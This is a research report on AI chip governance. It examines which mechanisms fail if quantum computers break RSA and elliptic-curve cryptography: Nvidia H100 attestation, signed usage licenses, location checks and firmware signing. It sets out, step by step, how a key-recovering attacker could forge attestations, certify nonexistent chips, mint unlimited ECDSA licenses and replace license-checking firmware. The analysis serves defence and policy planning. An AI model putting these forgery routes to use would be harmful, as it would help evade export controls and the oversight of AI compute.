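# Which hardware-enabled AI governance mechanisms fail if public-key cryptography breaks

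## The mechanisms, the cryptography beneath them and the attacker assumed

AI chip governance is the attempt to steer AI development through the specialized processors that developers use to train and run large models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) explains that chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely, and because a few companies dominate the supply (Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs draw enough power to be detectable, and that the number of operations they use gives regulators a rough measure of a model's capability.

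Governments want such control partly to enforce export restrictions. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), US officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has left the country. In one smuggling case it describes, a Malaysian shell company ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Governments also want to check what developers do with chips they hold lawfully. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Independent verification would be even more necessary under a treaty between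 rival states.

Most proposals to close these gaps build the control into the chip, and most of those depend on public-key cryptography, which pairs a secret number (the private key) with a published one (the public key). A large quantum computer would break the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. How much of a governance mechanism would then fail depends on what it uses the keys for.

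### The proposed mechanisms

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed report of its identity and firmware to a distant party, which checks it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that developers use it to prove facts such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over code or data. Parts of this already exist in Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip starts only with signed firmware and issues attestation reports. The long-lived private key in the silicon, called the identity key, certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports.

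With usage licenses, the chip receives a signed message instead of sending one. An authorizer (a regulator, a company or a group of states) signs a license allowing a particular chip to do a particular amount of work, and the chip stops or slows without a valid one. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into the license, a meter that counts clock cycles or some other sign of use, and a throttling action when the allowance runs out. One RAND proposal that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. The chip stores the authorizer's public key in memory that its owner cannot alter. Each license contains a device number, so that it works on only one chip, and a rising serial number, so that it cannot be reused. Other designs prevent reuse with a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip issues and the license must contain. Licenses can be delivered offline, by carrying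 them to a chip with no network connection.

To verify a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several landmarks narrows the area. The aim is to reveal smuggling. According to CNAS's working paper, an exporter could confirm that a chip is outside China without learning its exact address or what it is computing.

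Usage logs record what chips have done so that inspectors can check it later. Ansari summarizes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which firmware would periodically save a snapshot of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), compute a short fingerprint of it and store the fingerprint or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would then compare the logs of sampled chips with the training history that the developer declares, which works only if nobody can rewrite the logs unnoticed.

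Proofs about training are meant to show that the declared computation really took place. In the simplest version, a verifier replays selected stretches of the training run and compares the results. A cryptographic proof can also show that a computation was done correctly. Checking the proof is faster than repeating the computation, and the proof need not reveal the data. A SNARK is a short proof of this kind, and many SNARKs rely on elliptic curves. A STARK is longer and relies only on hash functions. Both must be sound, meaning that nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors hardware verification, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI at present.

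Physical limits restrict what a chip can do, whatever messages it receives. The usual example is a "fixed set" of chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but slowly with anything outside, so they are hard to assemble into a cluster big enough for frontier training. Ansari traces one figure, less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the set, to a consultation by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Inspecting data centers and metering their electricity also belong in this category. However, O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that depends on keys as much as a license does, because chips authenticate one another with cryptographic identities and a regulator can change the permitted cluster size by an authorized message.

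Several proposals combine these functions in one device. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. That processor could limit the size of training runs, require licenses or check claims about training data. Its rules would arrive as firmware updates, each signed by a quorum of authorized parties. Updates would be due regularly, for example every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

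The components of these mechanisms are on sale, but the governance systems themselves are mostly still proposals, so the literature can mislead about how much exists. CNAS's first report holds that much of the required functionality is already widespread on commercial chips, while *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that location verification and offline licensing do not exist on current hardware, and that manufacturers cannot add them later to chips without suitable firmware. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term and hardware off-switches as still needing research, and repeats an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment. Designers of a future license scheme can still choose its signature algorithm with quantum attacks in mind, but a chip already in a data center keeps whatever keys its maker fused into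 it.

### Hashes, shared secrets, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length string, without using a key. SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output, so the string works as a fingerprint of the data. An inspector who recorded a log's fingerprint last year can hash the log today and see whether anyone has changed it.

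For a log with millions of entries, operators use a Merkle tree. They hash each record, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single value remains at the top. A change to any record changes the top value. The operator usually signs and publishes this value as the signed tree head.

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The standard example is AES-256, which has a 256-bit key. The H100 already has dedicated AES circuits for traffic between the chip and its host computer. A related tool, the message authentication code (MAC), adds a tag that only holders of the shared key can compute, but it does not hide the message.

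A digital signature does a similar job with two keys, and very small numbers are enough to show the difference. Suppose a chip's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7, and suppose that the hash of its report is the number 4. To sign, the chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. A regulator who receives the report and the signature 16 raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and again takes the remainder after division by 33. The answer is 4, the hash of the report, so the signature is good. The regulator used only 33, 3 and the report, all of them public. (This is RSA in miniature; real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and real signatures add padding.)

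The chip and the regulator could instead share a secret key and use a message authentication code (MAC). The chip hashes the key together with the report and sends the result as a tag. The regulator cannot reverse the hash, so it can check the tag only by recomputing it from the same key. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore also make one. This may be acceptable between a company and its own chips, but it is awkward between two governments, because either could fabricate the other's reports and neither could prove to a third government that it had not. Each additional verifier is also another place the key could leak from. Signatures avoid both problems, which is why nearly all the designs above use them.

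A verifier also needs to know that the public key (33, 3) belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop. A certificate provides this assurance through a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip. The signer is a certificate authority, usually the manufacturer. Verifiers need to trust only the authority's public key to recognize millions of chips, including chips made after the verifier's software.

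Some designs identify a chip without a stored private key. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. Ansari lists PUFs as a possible basis for chip registries and notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

### The attacker

This report assumes a quantum-capable attacker, meaning one who can compute an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key but cannot in practice break AES-256 or SHA-256. Peter Shor published the algorithm for this attack in 1994, and the small example shows how it works. The key (33, 3) is secure only if an attacker can't factor 33 into 3 × 11, since anyone who knows the factors can easily compute the private key, 7. When successive powers of 5 are divided by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then repeat, with a period of 10.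 The remainder halfway through the cycle is 23. The numbers on either side of it, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, so the attacker can now compute the private key.

The period for a 600-digit number is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it with an effort that grows only moderately with the number's length. A variant of the same method breaks elliptic-curve keys. An elliptic-curve public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and Shor's algorithm recovers that secret number. Grover's search, the best general quantum attack on ciphers and hash functions, still needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find an AES-256 key or invert SHA-256, so AES-256, SHA-256 and SHA-384 all keep an ample margin.

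The attacker may well own the chip. Ordinary hardware security protects users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues observe that in chip governance the users themselves could be the attackers. Existing proposals therefore rely on physical protection to stop the owner from reading the private key out of the chip. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secrets and disables the chip. These protections do not stop an attacker with a capable quantum computer, who can take the public key from a certificate and compute the private key without access to the chip. The attack leaves the enclosure intact, so inspecting it would not reveal that the key had been compromised.

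Whether an attack can be detected affects how officials grade threats. CNAS's first report distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert attacker will spend heavily but wants to avoid being caught. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, because it can't be made impossible. That is a sensible standard against physical attack, but tamper evidence does not help detect a forged signature, which is mathematically identical to a real one.

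### Two meanings of a break

"Public-key cryptography breaks" can mean that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography fail while their replacements remain secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If only the old schemes fail, a chip that checks ML-DSA signatures is safe.

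"Public-key cryptography breaks" can also mean that lattice signatures fail, which would leave hash-based signatures. To sign a one-bit message with a hash-based scheme, the signer first picks two random secrets, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes the hash of each. The signer then signs "yes" by revealing the first secret, which anyone can hash and compare with the published value. Forging "no" would require inverting the other hash. Each pair of secrets can be used only once, so practical schemes combine many one-time keys under a Merkle tree. In stateful versions, the signer must track which keys have been used, because reusing one can allow forgeries. NIST has also standardized a stateless version, which doesn't require this tracking but has larger signatures.

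The second kind of break was only a general worry until November 30, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattices, one of which describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the lattice sizes in use, the new method needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the panel's lower bound on the computation required as a 302-digit number. The new method outperforms earlier attacks only on lattices much larger than any in use.

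Even so, the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family to which both standards belong, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects improvements to the attack soon and recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency wrote on December 2 of "a significant threat" from unspecified discoveries by AI companies, while the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA saw no immediate or widespread threat. The published mathematics better supports the second view, and the main case to plan for is still one in which only RSA and elliptic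 curves fail. A lattice failure is worth planning for mainly where a key or an algorithm is fixed in silicon. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes outdated, the hardware has to be replaced.

### What decides whether a mechanism fails

The first of three differences between the mechanisms is whose key the attacker recovers. In attestation and location checks, it is the chip's key or the certificate authority's; in licensing, it is the authorizer's; and in logging, it is the log operator's. For licenses, *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how institutions might govern AI agents, locates governance authority in the signing key, so anyone who can compute that key has the regulator's powers.

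What an attacker can do with a single recovered key depends on whose key it is. A chip's identity key lets the attacker impersonate only that chip, so impersonating a thousand chips means recovering a thousand keys. A certificate authority's key lets the attacker certify any number of nonexistent chips. An authorizer's key lets the attacker issue licenses for every chip that trusts it. If a quorum must sign, the attacker has to recover several keys, but the work grows only in proportion to their number.

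The last question is whether some part of the mechanism needs no key. The signal delay in a location check is physical, so a forged signature cannot shorten it, but it can let a different device, closer to the landmark, answer in the chip's name. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) drops the manufacturer's keys and ties the timing to a fingerprint of the hardware, though by its own account this gives weaker guarantees. A log's hash in an inspector's own files, the absence of a network link and an electricity meter also don't depend on RSA.

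Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer forging a chip's credential. When the security company Project Eleven (2026) awarded a prize for a quantum attack on an elliptic-curve key in April 2026, the largest public one it could find had recovered a 15-bit key. A laptop can try all 32,767 possibilities for such a key in a moment, and keys in real use have 256 bits or more. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview that also promotes its author's encryption software, compares machines of about 100 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with estimates of 19,397 to 500,000 for a real attack. The case that particular mechanisms would fail therefore rests on indirect evidence. Vendor specifications and published designs show which key protects which message. Keys that attackers have already extracted by classical means show what a forger can do with one, and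 cost estimates suggest which keys would be worth attacking first. The parts that might survive can be studied more directly, through timing measurements, security proofs, laboratory tests of shared secrets and hardware fingerprints, and physical observation of data centers.

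## What vendor documents and reverse engineering show about forged attestation

Remote attestation is the only mechanism above that buyers can already use, because Nvidia built it into the H100. Nvidia included it for confidential computing, which lets a customer run a program on a rented machine while preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The customer checks the chip's signed report before sending any data. A regulator would check for different things but rely on the same keys.

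Nvidia keeps most of the firmware secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the attestation process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added recording code to the open-source part of Nvidia's driver, captured reports and certificates from a working H100, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives Nvidia's own account.

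### How an H100 proves its identity

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into each chip, using fuses that nobody can rewrite. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. An Nvidia certificate authority called the provisioner signs a certificate for the public key.

Whenever the chip restarts, permanent code in the silicon loads the firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip then combines its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware components to produce the attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for that key. The calculation has no random input, so the chip produces the same attestation key after every full reset until someone changes one of those components.

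A verifier first collects five certificates. Two come from the chip, one for the attestation key and one for the identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioner, the chip model and the root authority. The verifier replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures that link the certificates and queries an Nvidia server to see whether any have been revoked.

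The verifier also sends a nonce of at least 128 bits, and the chip returns a report that includes the nonce and is signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the startup firmware. The verifier downloads reference files that list the acceptable hashes for those versions, checks the files' signatures through a separate certificate chain, and compares the hashes with those in the report. It rejects the chip if any hash doesn't match.

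*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), explains why even a chip that runs only signed firmware needs attestation. Firmware with a genuine signature can still have a security flaw, or Nvidia may have withdrawn it since. The machine's owner can also change the chip's security settings. Attestation is meant to reveal both the firmware problems and the changed settings.

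### The algorithms Nvidia names

Nvidia's documentation repeatedly names ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature, on the 384-bit curve P-384. The clearest list is on a page, updated in March 2026, about the GB200 switch system, the networking equipment that connects Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips within a rack. The page lists five components that sign attestation reports. All five use ECDSA on P-384 with the hash function SHA-384, and no alternative is listed for any of them. The list does not include the AI chips themselves.

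Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the revocation service includes a sample reply about GH100, the chip inside the H100. The server that signed the reply has a P-384 key. The authority that certifies reference values for GH100 signed the server's certificate with ECDSA, so it also depends on elliptic curves.

Nertney confirms that the H100's identity key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. Neither he nor the attestation section of Gu and colleagues' paper names an algorithm for the attestation key or for the authorities above the identity key. The omission hardly matters for the attestation key, because an attacker who has computed the identity key can use it to certify a new attestation key of whatever type the verifier accepts.

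The certificate authorities' algorithms matter more, because they determine whether an attacker can forge credentials for chips that don't exist. These algorithms are by far most likely to be based on elliptic curves, since Nvidia uses elliptic curves wherever it names an algorithm and was already making H100s before NIST published its post-quantum standards in 2024.

The attacker could easily find the public keys needed to compute the private ones. Every verifier receives a chip's certificates during the check. According to Nertney, an Nvidia service also supplies the identity certificate to anyone with the chip's device number, and Nvidia offers some of its certificate chains and public keys for download.

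### What each key would allow

An attacker who computes a chip's private attestation key can sign false reports for that chip. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifiers return, includes a check that compares the report with a firmware identifier in the attestation certificate, so the forger has to report the firmware that produced the key. This restriction is weak because the chip's owner can copy the certificate while the chip is running approved firmware, compute the private key, switch to a flawed older version and continue to report the approved one.

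Someone who holds the identity key avoids even this restriction, because they can certify new attestation keys with any firmware identifier and keep them all in ordinary software. A server could then keep answering attestation requests for an H100 that its owner had sold or moved abroad. Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate if it found out, but it could not give the chip a new fused key, so revocation would also leave the genuine chip without a valid identity.

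The attacker can use the provisioner's key to certify identity keys for H100s that never existed. The root authority's key allows the same forgery, because the attacker can use it to create a new provisioner. The verifier's own copy of the root certificate lets it detect a driver that supplies a false root, but it would not stop either forgery, because the attacker's certificates would carry valid signatures from the real root.

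An attacker who has the key that signs reference files can list bad firmware as good. If Nvidia has withdrawn a firmware version because of a flaw, but the chip still accepts its genuine signature, the attacker only has to forge a reference file that includes the old version's hashes. To run their own firmware, the attacker would also have to forge a firmware signature. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of three certificates for newer reference files, belonging to a root, a product-specific authority and the signer, and an attacker would need only one of the three keys to forge a file.

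An attacker who recovers the revocation server's key can present revoked chips as valid. In Nvidia's sample, each reply lasts a day, but the server's certificate ran from October 2023 to October 2026, so an attacker who recovered the key early could have signed false replies for years. The certificate is also marked so that verifiers need not check whether it has been revoked.

An attacker still has to get false reference files and revocation replies to the verifier, which normally gets the real ones from Nvidia's servers. This is fairly easy for an owner who runs the verifier in their own data center. If the verifier is on a regulator's premises, the attacker also has to intercept the regulator's connection to Nvidia.

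Verifiers can avoid most of this work by using Nvidia's cloud service, which checks the evidence and returns a signed verdict. An attacker who computed the service's signing key could issue a "pass" for any chip without producing a report. Nertney describes certificates for this key that last only 24 hours, so the attacker would have to compute the key within a day or attack the longer-lived authority that issues the certificates.

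The security company CENSUS raised a similar concern about Intel's equivalent service in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), for which its engineers tested H100s with Intel processors on Google Cloud. They warned that a customer who accepts a signed verdict without comparing it with the original evidence is trusting the service instead of the hardware. They also found and reported a bug in Intel's service. Checking the evidence locally removes the verdict key from the chain of trust but leaves the other keys. The verifier described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still relies on Nvidia's servers for reference values and revocation status, as does the local verifier that Intel offers for Nvidia chips.

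| Key the attacker computes | Algorithm named | What it covers | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | None | One chip | Until the relevant firmware changes |
| Identity key | 384-bit elliptic curve | One chip | Life of the chip, unless revoked |
| Provisioner or root authority | None | Any number of invented chips | Not stated |
| Reference-value authority | ECDSA with SHA-384 | Every chip checked against its files | Not stated |
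| Revocation server | ECDSA on P-384 | Every chip whose status it reports | Three years in Nvidia's sample |
| Cloud verdict key | None | Every chip the service judges | 24 hours |

### Nonces and registers of known chips

A nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but it does not stop someone who has the private key. The forger can put the new nonce into a false report and sign it as the chip would. Making the nonce longer or requesting reports more often does not help, because each forged signature takes no longer than a genuine one.

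A stronger defense is a register of genuine chips' public keys, which Nvidia could compile because it keeps the public half of every identity key. A verifier that accepted only listed keys would reject an invented chip even if its certificates passed every check, so the provisioner's key would lose most of its usefulness to an attacker.

The existing revocation check can't replace a register. Nvidia's sample request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not its public key. An attacker with the provisioner's key could give an invented chip the serial number of a real one, and the server would correctly report that the certificate with that number was good. The register also has to reach verifiers safely, because the attacker can forge a new version if verifiers trust it only because of an elliptic-curve signature.

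A register can't detect a copied chip, because the copy uses a private key that matches a listed public one. Verifiers might notice if the original and the copy both answered at the same time, especially with different firmware. But an owner hiding a chip would want to keep the original offline and let only the copy respond. The register does at least force the attacker to compute a separate identity key for each hidden chip.

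### The processor beside the AI chip

The H100 can provide confidential computing only with a processor that can isolate a virtual machine (a simulated computer running its own software) from the physical computer's owner. Gu and colleagues used an AMD processor with an isolation feature called SEV-SNP, and CENSUS used Intel's equivalent, TDX. In both cases, the processor attests to the virtual machine, and software inside the virtual machine checks the H100.

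CENSUS found that Intel's keys form a chain much like Nvidia's. An elliptic-curve attestation key, derived from a secret fused into the processor, signs the report, and a platform certification key certifies the attestation key. The main difference is that Intel can derive the private half of the platform certification key, so it could re-sign an altered report and the chain would still verify. CENSUS considers this unlikely but possible. An attacker with a quantum computer able to break these keys could do the same for any processor whose certificate they had seen.

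A forged Intel report matters even if the H100's own report is genuine. According to CENSUS, the H100's report covers its firmware but not the driver on the processor's side. Only the processor's attestation can show that nobody has altered the driver. With a forged Intel report, the owner could pair a genuine H100 with a modified driver and interfere with the encrypted connection between them. Using post-quantum signatures only on the H100 would not prevent this.

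An attacker could also compromise the connection without forging a signature. Nertney explains that the driver and the H100 agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the other's value with its own private number. Shor's algorithm can recover the secret from the public values. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the H100 and the driver derive from the secret to encrypt or authenticate their traffic.

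The machine's owner can tap the wires between the processor and the H100. An owner with a quantum computer could record the key exchange, compute the secret and read everything that followed without breaking AES-256. If the owner computed the secret before the session ended, they could also alter the traffic. That would undermine any scheme in which attested software counts the computation used in a training run, because the owner could change the work after the check. The key derivation method lets both sides add a secret they already share, which would block the attack, but CENSUS found that Nvidia's driver does not use this option.

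### Post-quantum standards and the hardware on sale

The exchange between the driver and the H100 uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that devices use to prove their identity and firmware to one another. The industry group DMTF maintains the standard and published version 1.4 in May 2025 (*Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*). The accompanying slides, DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), list ML-DSA, ML-KEM and SLH-DSA (NIST's stateless hash-based signature). According to *Post-quantum security in platform management*, a blog post by PQShield, which sells post-quantum products, version 1.4 is the first to support post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange.

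Even when a standard supports post-quantum signatures, two devices can use them only if each has hardware or firmware that can produce them and a certificate chain that uses them at every level. Nvidia's page on the GB200 switch system, updated ten months after DMTF released SPDM 1.4, still lists SPDM 1.1 for the components that use the protocol.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is harder to judge. Nvidia advertises it as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform includes hardware-level attestation. But confidential computing can cover more chips without a new signature algorithm, so these descriptions are not evidence that Rubin is post-quantum.

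Nvidia could easily switch the signatures its servers put on reference files, revocation replies and cloud verdicts to ML-DSA by updating those servers and the verifiers' software. The identity key would be harder to change. If a firmware update gave an H100 an ML-DSA attestation key certified by the old elliptic-curve identity key, an attacker who had computed the identity key could certify a false ML-DSA key in the same way.

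Nvidia would instead have to sign a new certificate for each chip under a post-quantum authority while the old identity key could still prove which chip sent the request. Once attackers can compute those keys, a request from a genuine H100 looks the same as one from a copy, and Nvidia would need to identify the chip by other means, such as physical inspection.

Regulators cannot currently issue their own certificates for the separate security controllers that guard the firmware of other components, such as those in the GB200 switch system. Nvidia (2025) states that all of these controllers carry certificates under an Nvidia root and that it does not support anyone else's. Post-quantum attestation from them would therefore depend on Nvidia's timetable.

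### What remains hidden inside the chip

Gu and colleagues could observe messages entering or leaving the H100, but not the calculations inside it. They could not determine which of its internal processors signs the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents describe a different processor doing this than a 2023 talk at GTC, the company's conference, did. The researchers think the difference does not matter for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

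Direct probing has similar limits. In another experiment, the researchers read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's block of control registers, the small memory cells through which software configures the chip. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 positions still returned a value other than zero or an error code. No public document explains what most of the registers do, so the researchers could not say whether the exposed ones were dangerous. Outside measurements also cannot confirm Nertney's statement that Nvidia destroys its copies of the identity keys.

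The most important unknown for post-quantum repair is whether the H100 derives its attestation key from its identity key or from a separate fused secret. Gu and colleagues describe the identity key as fused and write that the chip mixes its "fused secret" with firmware measurements, but they do not establish whether the two are the same number. If the secret is separate, a quantum attacker who computed the identity key would not learn it, and updated firmware could perhaps use it to derive an ML-DSA key that the attacker could not reproduce. If the secret is the identity key, an attacker who knew the derivation method could derive the ML-DSA key too. H100s already in data centers would then need somewhere else to keep a new secret, or their owners would have to replace them.

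## What the published designs show about forged usage licenses

The chip itself checks a usage license, so a forger doesn't need to deceive a regulator, only to pass the check on a chip the forger probably owns. The evidence comes from design papers because nobody yet sells an AI chip that works this way. James Petrie wrote the two most detailed designs and helped write the sealed-enclosure proposal described earlier.

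### A license check in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) described the simplest licensing scheme he thought a chipmaker could deliver quickly, as a firmware update to chips it had already sold. Each license is a small signed file that grants one chip a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

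When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a stored license and makes four checks. The license's device number must match the chip's. The license number must be higher than any the chip has used. The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance). The signature must be valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware file. If the license passes, the firmware records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run until the meter reaches zero. Without a valid license, the chip does no computation.

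The scheme needs three hardware features. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading software that lacks the license check. Rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise, stops the owner from going back to genuine firmware that predates licensing. Secure memory keeps the record of used licenses when the power is off and prevents the owner from rewriting it. Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has all three, although he could not tell how much of its secure memory was free. A chip without enough free secure memory could instead send the regulator a fresh random request each time it starts, and run only after the regulator had signed it.

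Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. He accepted that someone with expensive equipment might defeat the check on individual chips, and his next design addresses that weakness.

### License checks built into the circuit

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check out of firmware and repeating it in thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block is a small independent circuit that controls an essential function, such as routing data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

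Each block starts with an allowance of zero at power-on. It generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise, and the chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, who signs a license for it. The block checks the ECDSA signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function that the block controls stops.

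Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any past license, which would let the owner reuse it, at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after five years of licensing a million chips. (He counts ten times as many past licenses as his own assumptions imply, which makes the estimate too cautious.)

The design repeats the blocks to defeat physical attacks. An attacker who edits the circuit with an ion beam, or disrupts it with voltage pulses, has to succeed on thousands of blocks without damaging the logic next to them. The blocks also contain no secret to steal, because checking a signature takes only the public key. Petrie wanted the design to stop a covert billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His harder case is a government that may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

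### Forging a license

ECDSA starts from a published point *G* on an elliptic curve. The authorizer's private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, which is *G* added to itself *d* times. To sign a license, the authorizer hashes the nonce and the allowance to get a number *z*, picks a random number *k*, and computes two values:

*r* = the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*

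*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*

The arithmetic uses remainders, as in the earlier RSA example. The license contains *r* and *s*. The block computes the point (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q* and accepts the license if the point's horizontal coordinate is *r*. A genuine license always passes because *Q* equals *dG*, which makes the sum equal to *kG*, whose horizontal coordinate is *r*.

An outsider lacks only the private key *d*, which Shor's algorithm can compute from the public key *Q*. The attacker then reads the nonce from a block, chooses an allowance, picks a random *k* and computes *r* and *s* exactly as the authorizer would. Keeping *Q* secret would not help much, because anyone with one genuine license can use its *r*, *s* and *z* to calculate a short list of points that includes *Q*.

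All the chips in a batch check licenses against the same *Q*, so a single quantum computation lets an attacker forge unlimited licenses for the whole batch. The redundancy of 10,000 blocks per chip multiplies a physical attacker's work by 10,000, but a forger could license all of them in seconds because an ordinary computer can make thousands of ECDSA signatures a second.

Forging attestations for many chips is much harder than forging their licenses. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to compute 10,000 identity keys to impersonate them all, but only one authorizer's key to license them.

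Licenses for the 2024 firmware design would be just as easy to forge, and the forger could hide the fraud by reusing the number of a real license. If the regulator issued license 57 for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, the owner could discard it and sign a different license 57 for 10<sup>18</sup> cycles, enough to run the chip for about 19 years. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more, so that owners cannot stockpile them. That check would not reveal the forgery, because the chip would correctly report that it had used license 57.

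*Resourced Authority* sets a maximum allowance in the chip that no license can exceed. This cap would force the owner to forge more licenses, and their numbers would then exceed those in the regulator's records. But a forger who does not mind the mismatch can keep signing new licenses, so a cap would limit total use only if it applied to a period of time rather than to each license. It would also have to be somewhere the attacker cannot reprogram, but the paper puts it in a programmable layer of the chip.

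### Replacing the firmware

An attacker can also replace the program that checks the license. In the 2024 design, only the manufacturer's signature on the firmware file protects the regulator's public key from alteration. An attacker who computes the manufacturer's signing key can delete the license check, give the altered file a higher version number and sign it. Rollback protection blocks only lower version numbers, so the chip would accept the file as an update. Petrie discusses this danger for a stolen key or a disloyal employee, but an attacker who could compute the key with a quantum computer would need neither.

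The H100 starts in stages, and Gu and colleagues traced the signature checks between them. Permanent code in the H100 checks the first piece of firmware, as does a separate Microchip security controller on boards that have one. That firmware then checks the next piece using a driver message that contains a hash, a public key and a signature. The driver runs on the owner's computer, so the attacker can get the public key there.

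Gu and colleagues do not name the signature algorithm in their account of the startup sequence, and it does not appear in the passage of Nvidia's product brief that Petrie quotes. It is most likely RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, but this is less certain than for Nvidia's certificates. NIST approved stateful hash-based signatures in 2020, and firmware is one of their main intended uses, so Nvidia could have built one into the H100.

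If the firmware signature uses RSA or elliptic curves, switching the license to symmetric cryptography would not protect the scheme. Suppose the regulator and the chip share an AES-256 key, and each license carries a tag made with that key. An attacker who can break public-key cryptography cannot forge the tag, but can forge the firmware signature and install firmware that skips the tag check.

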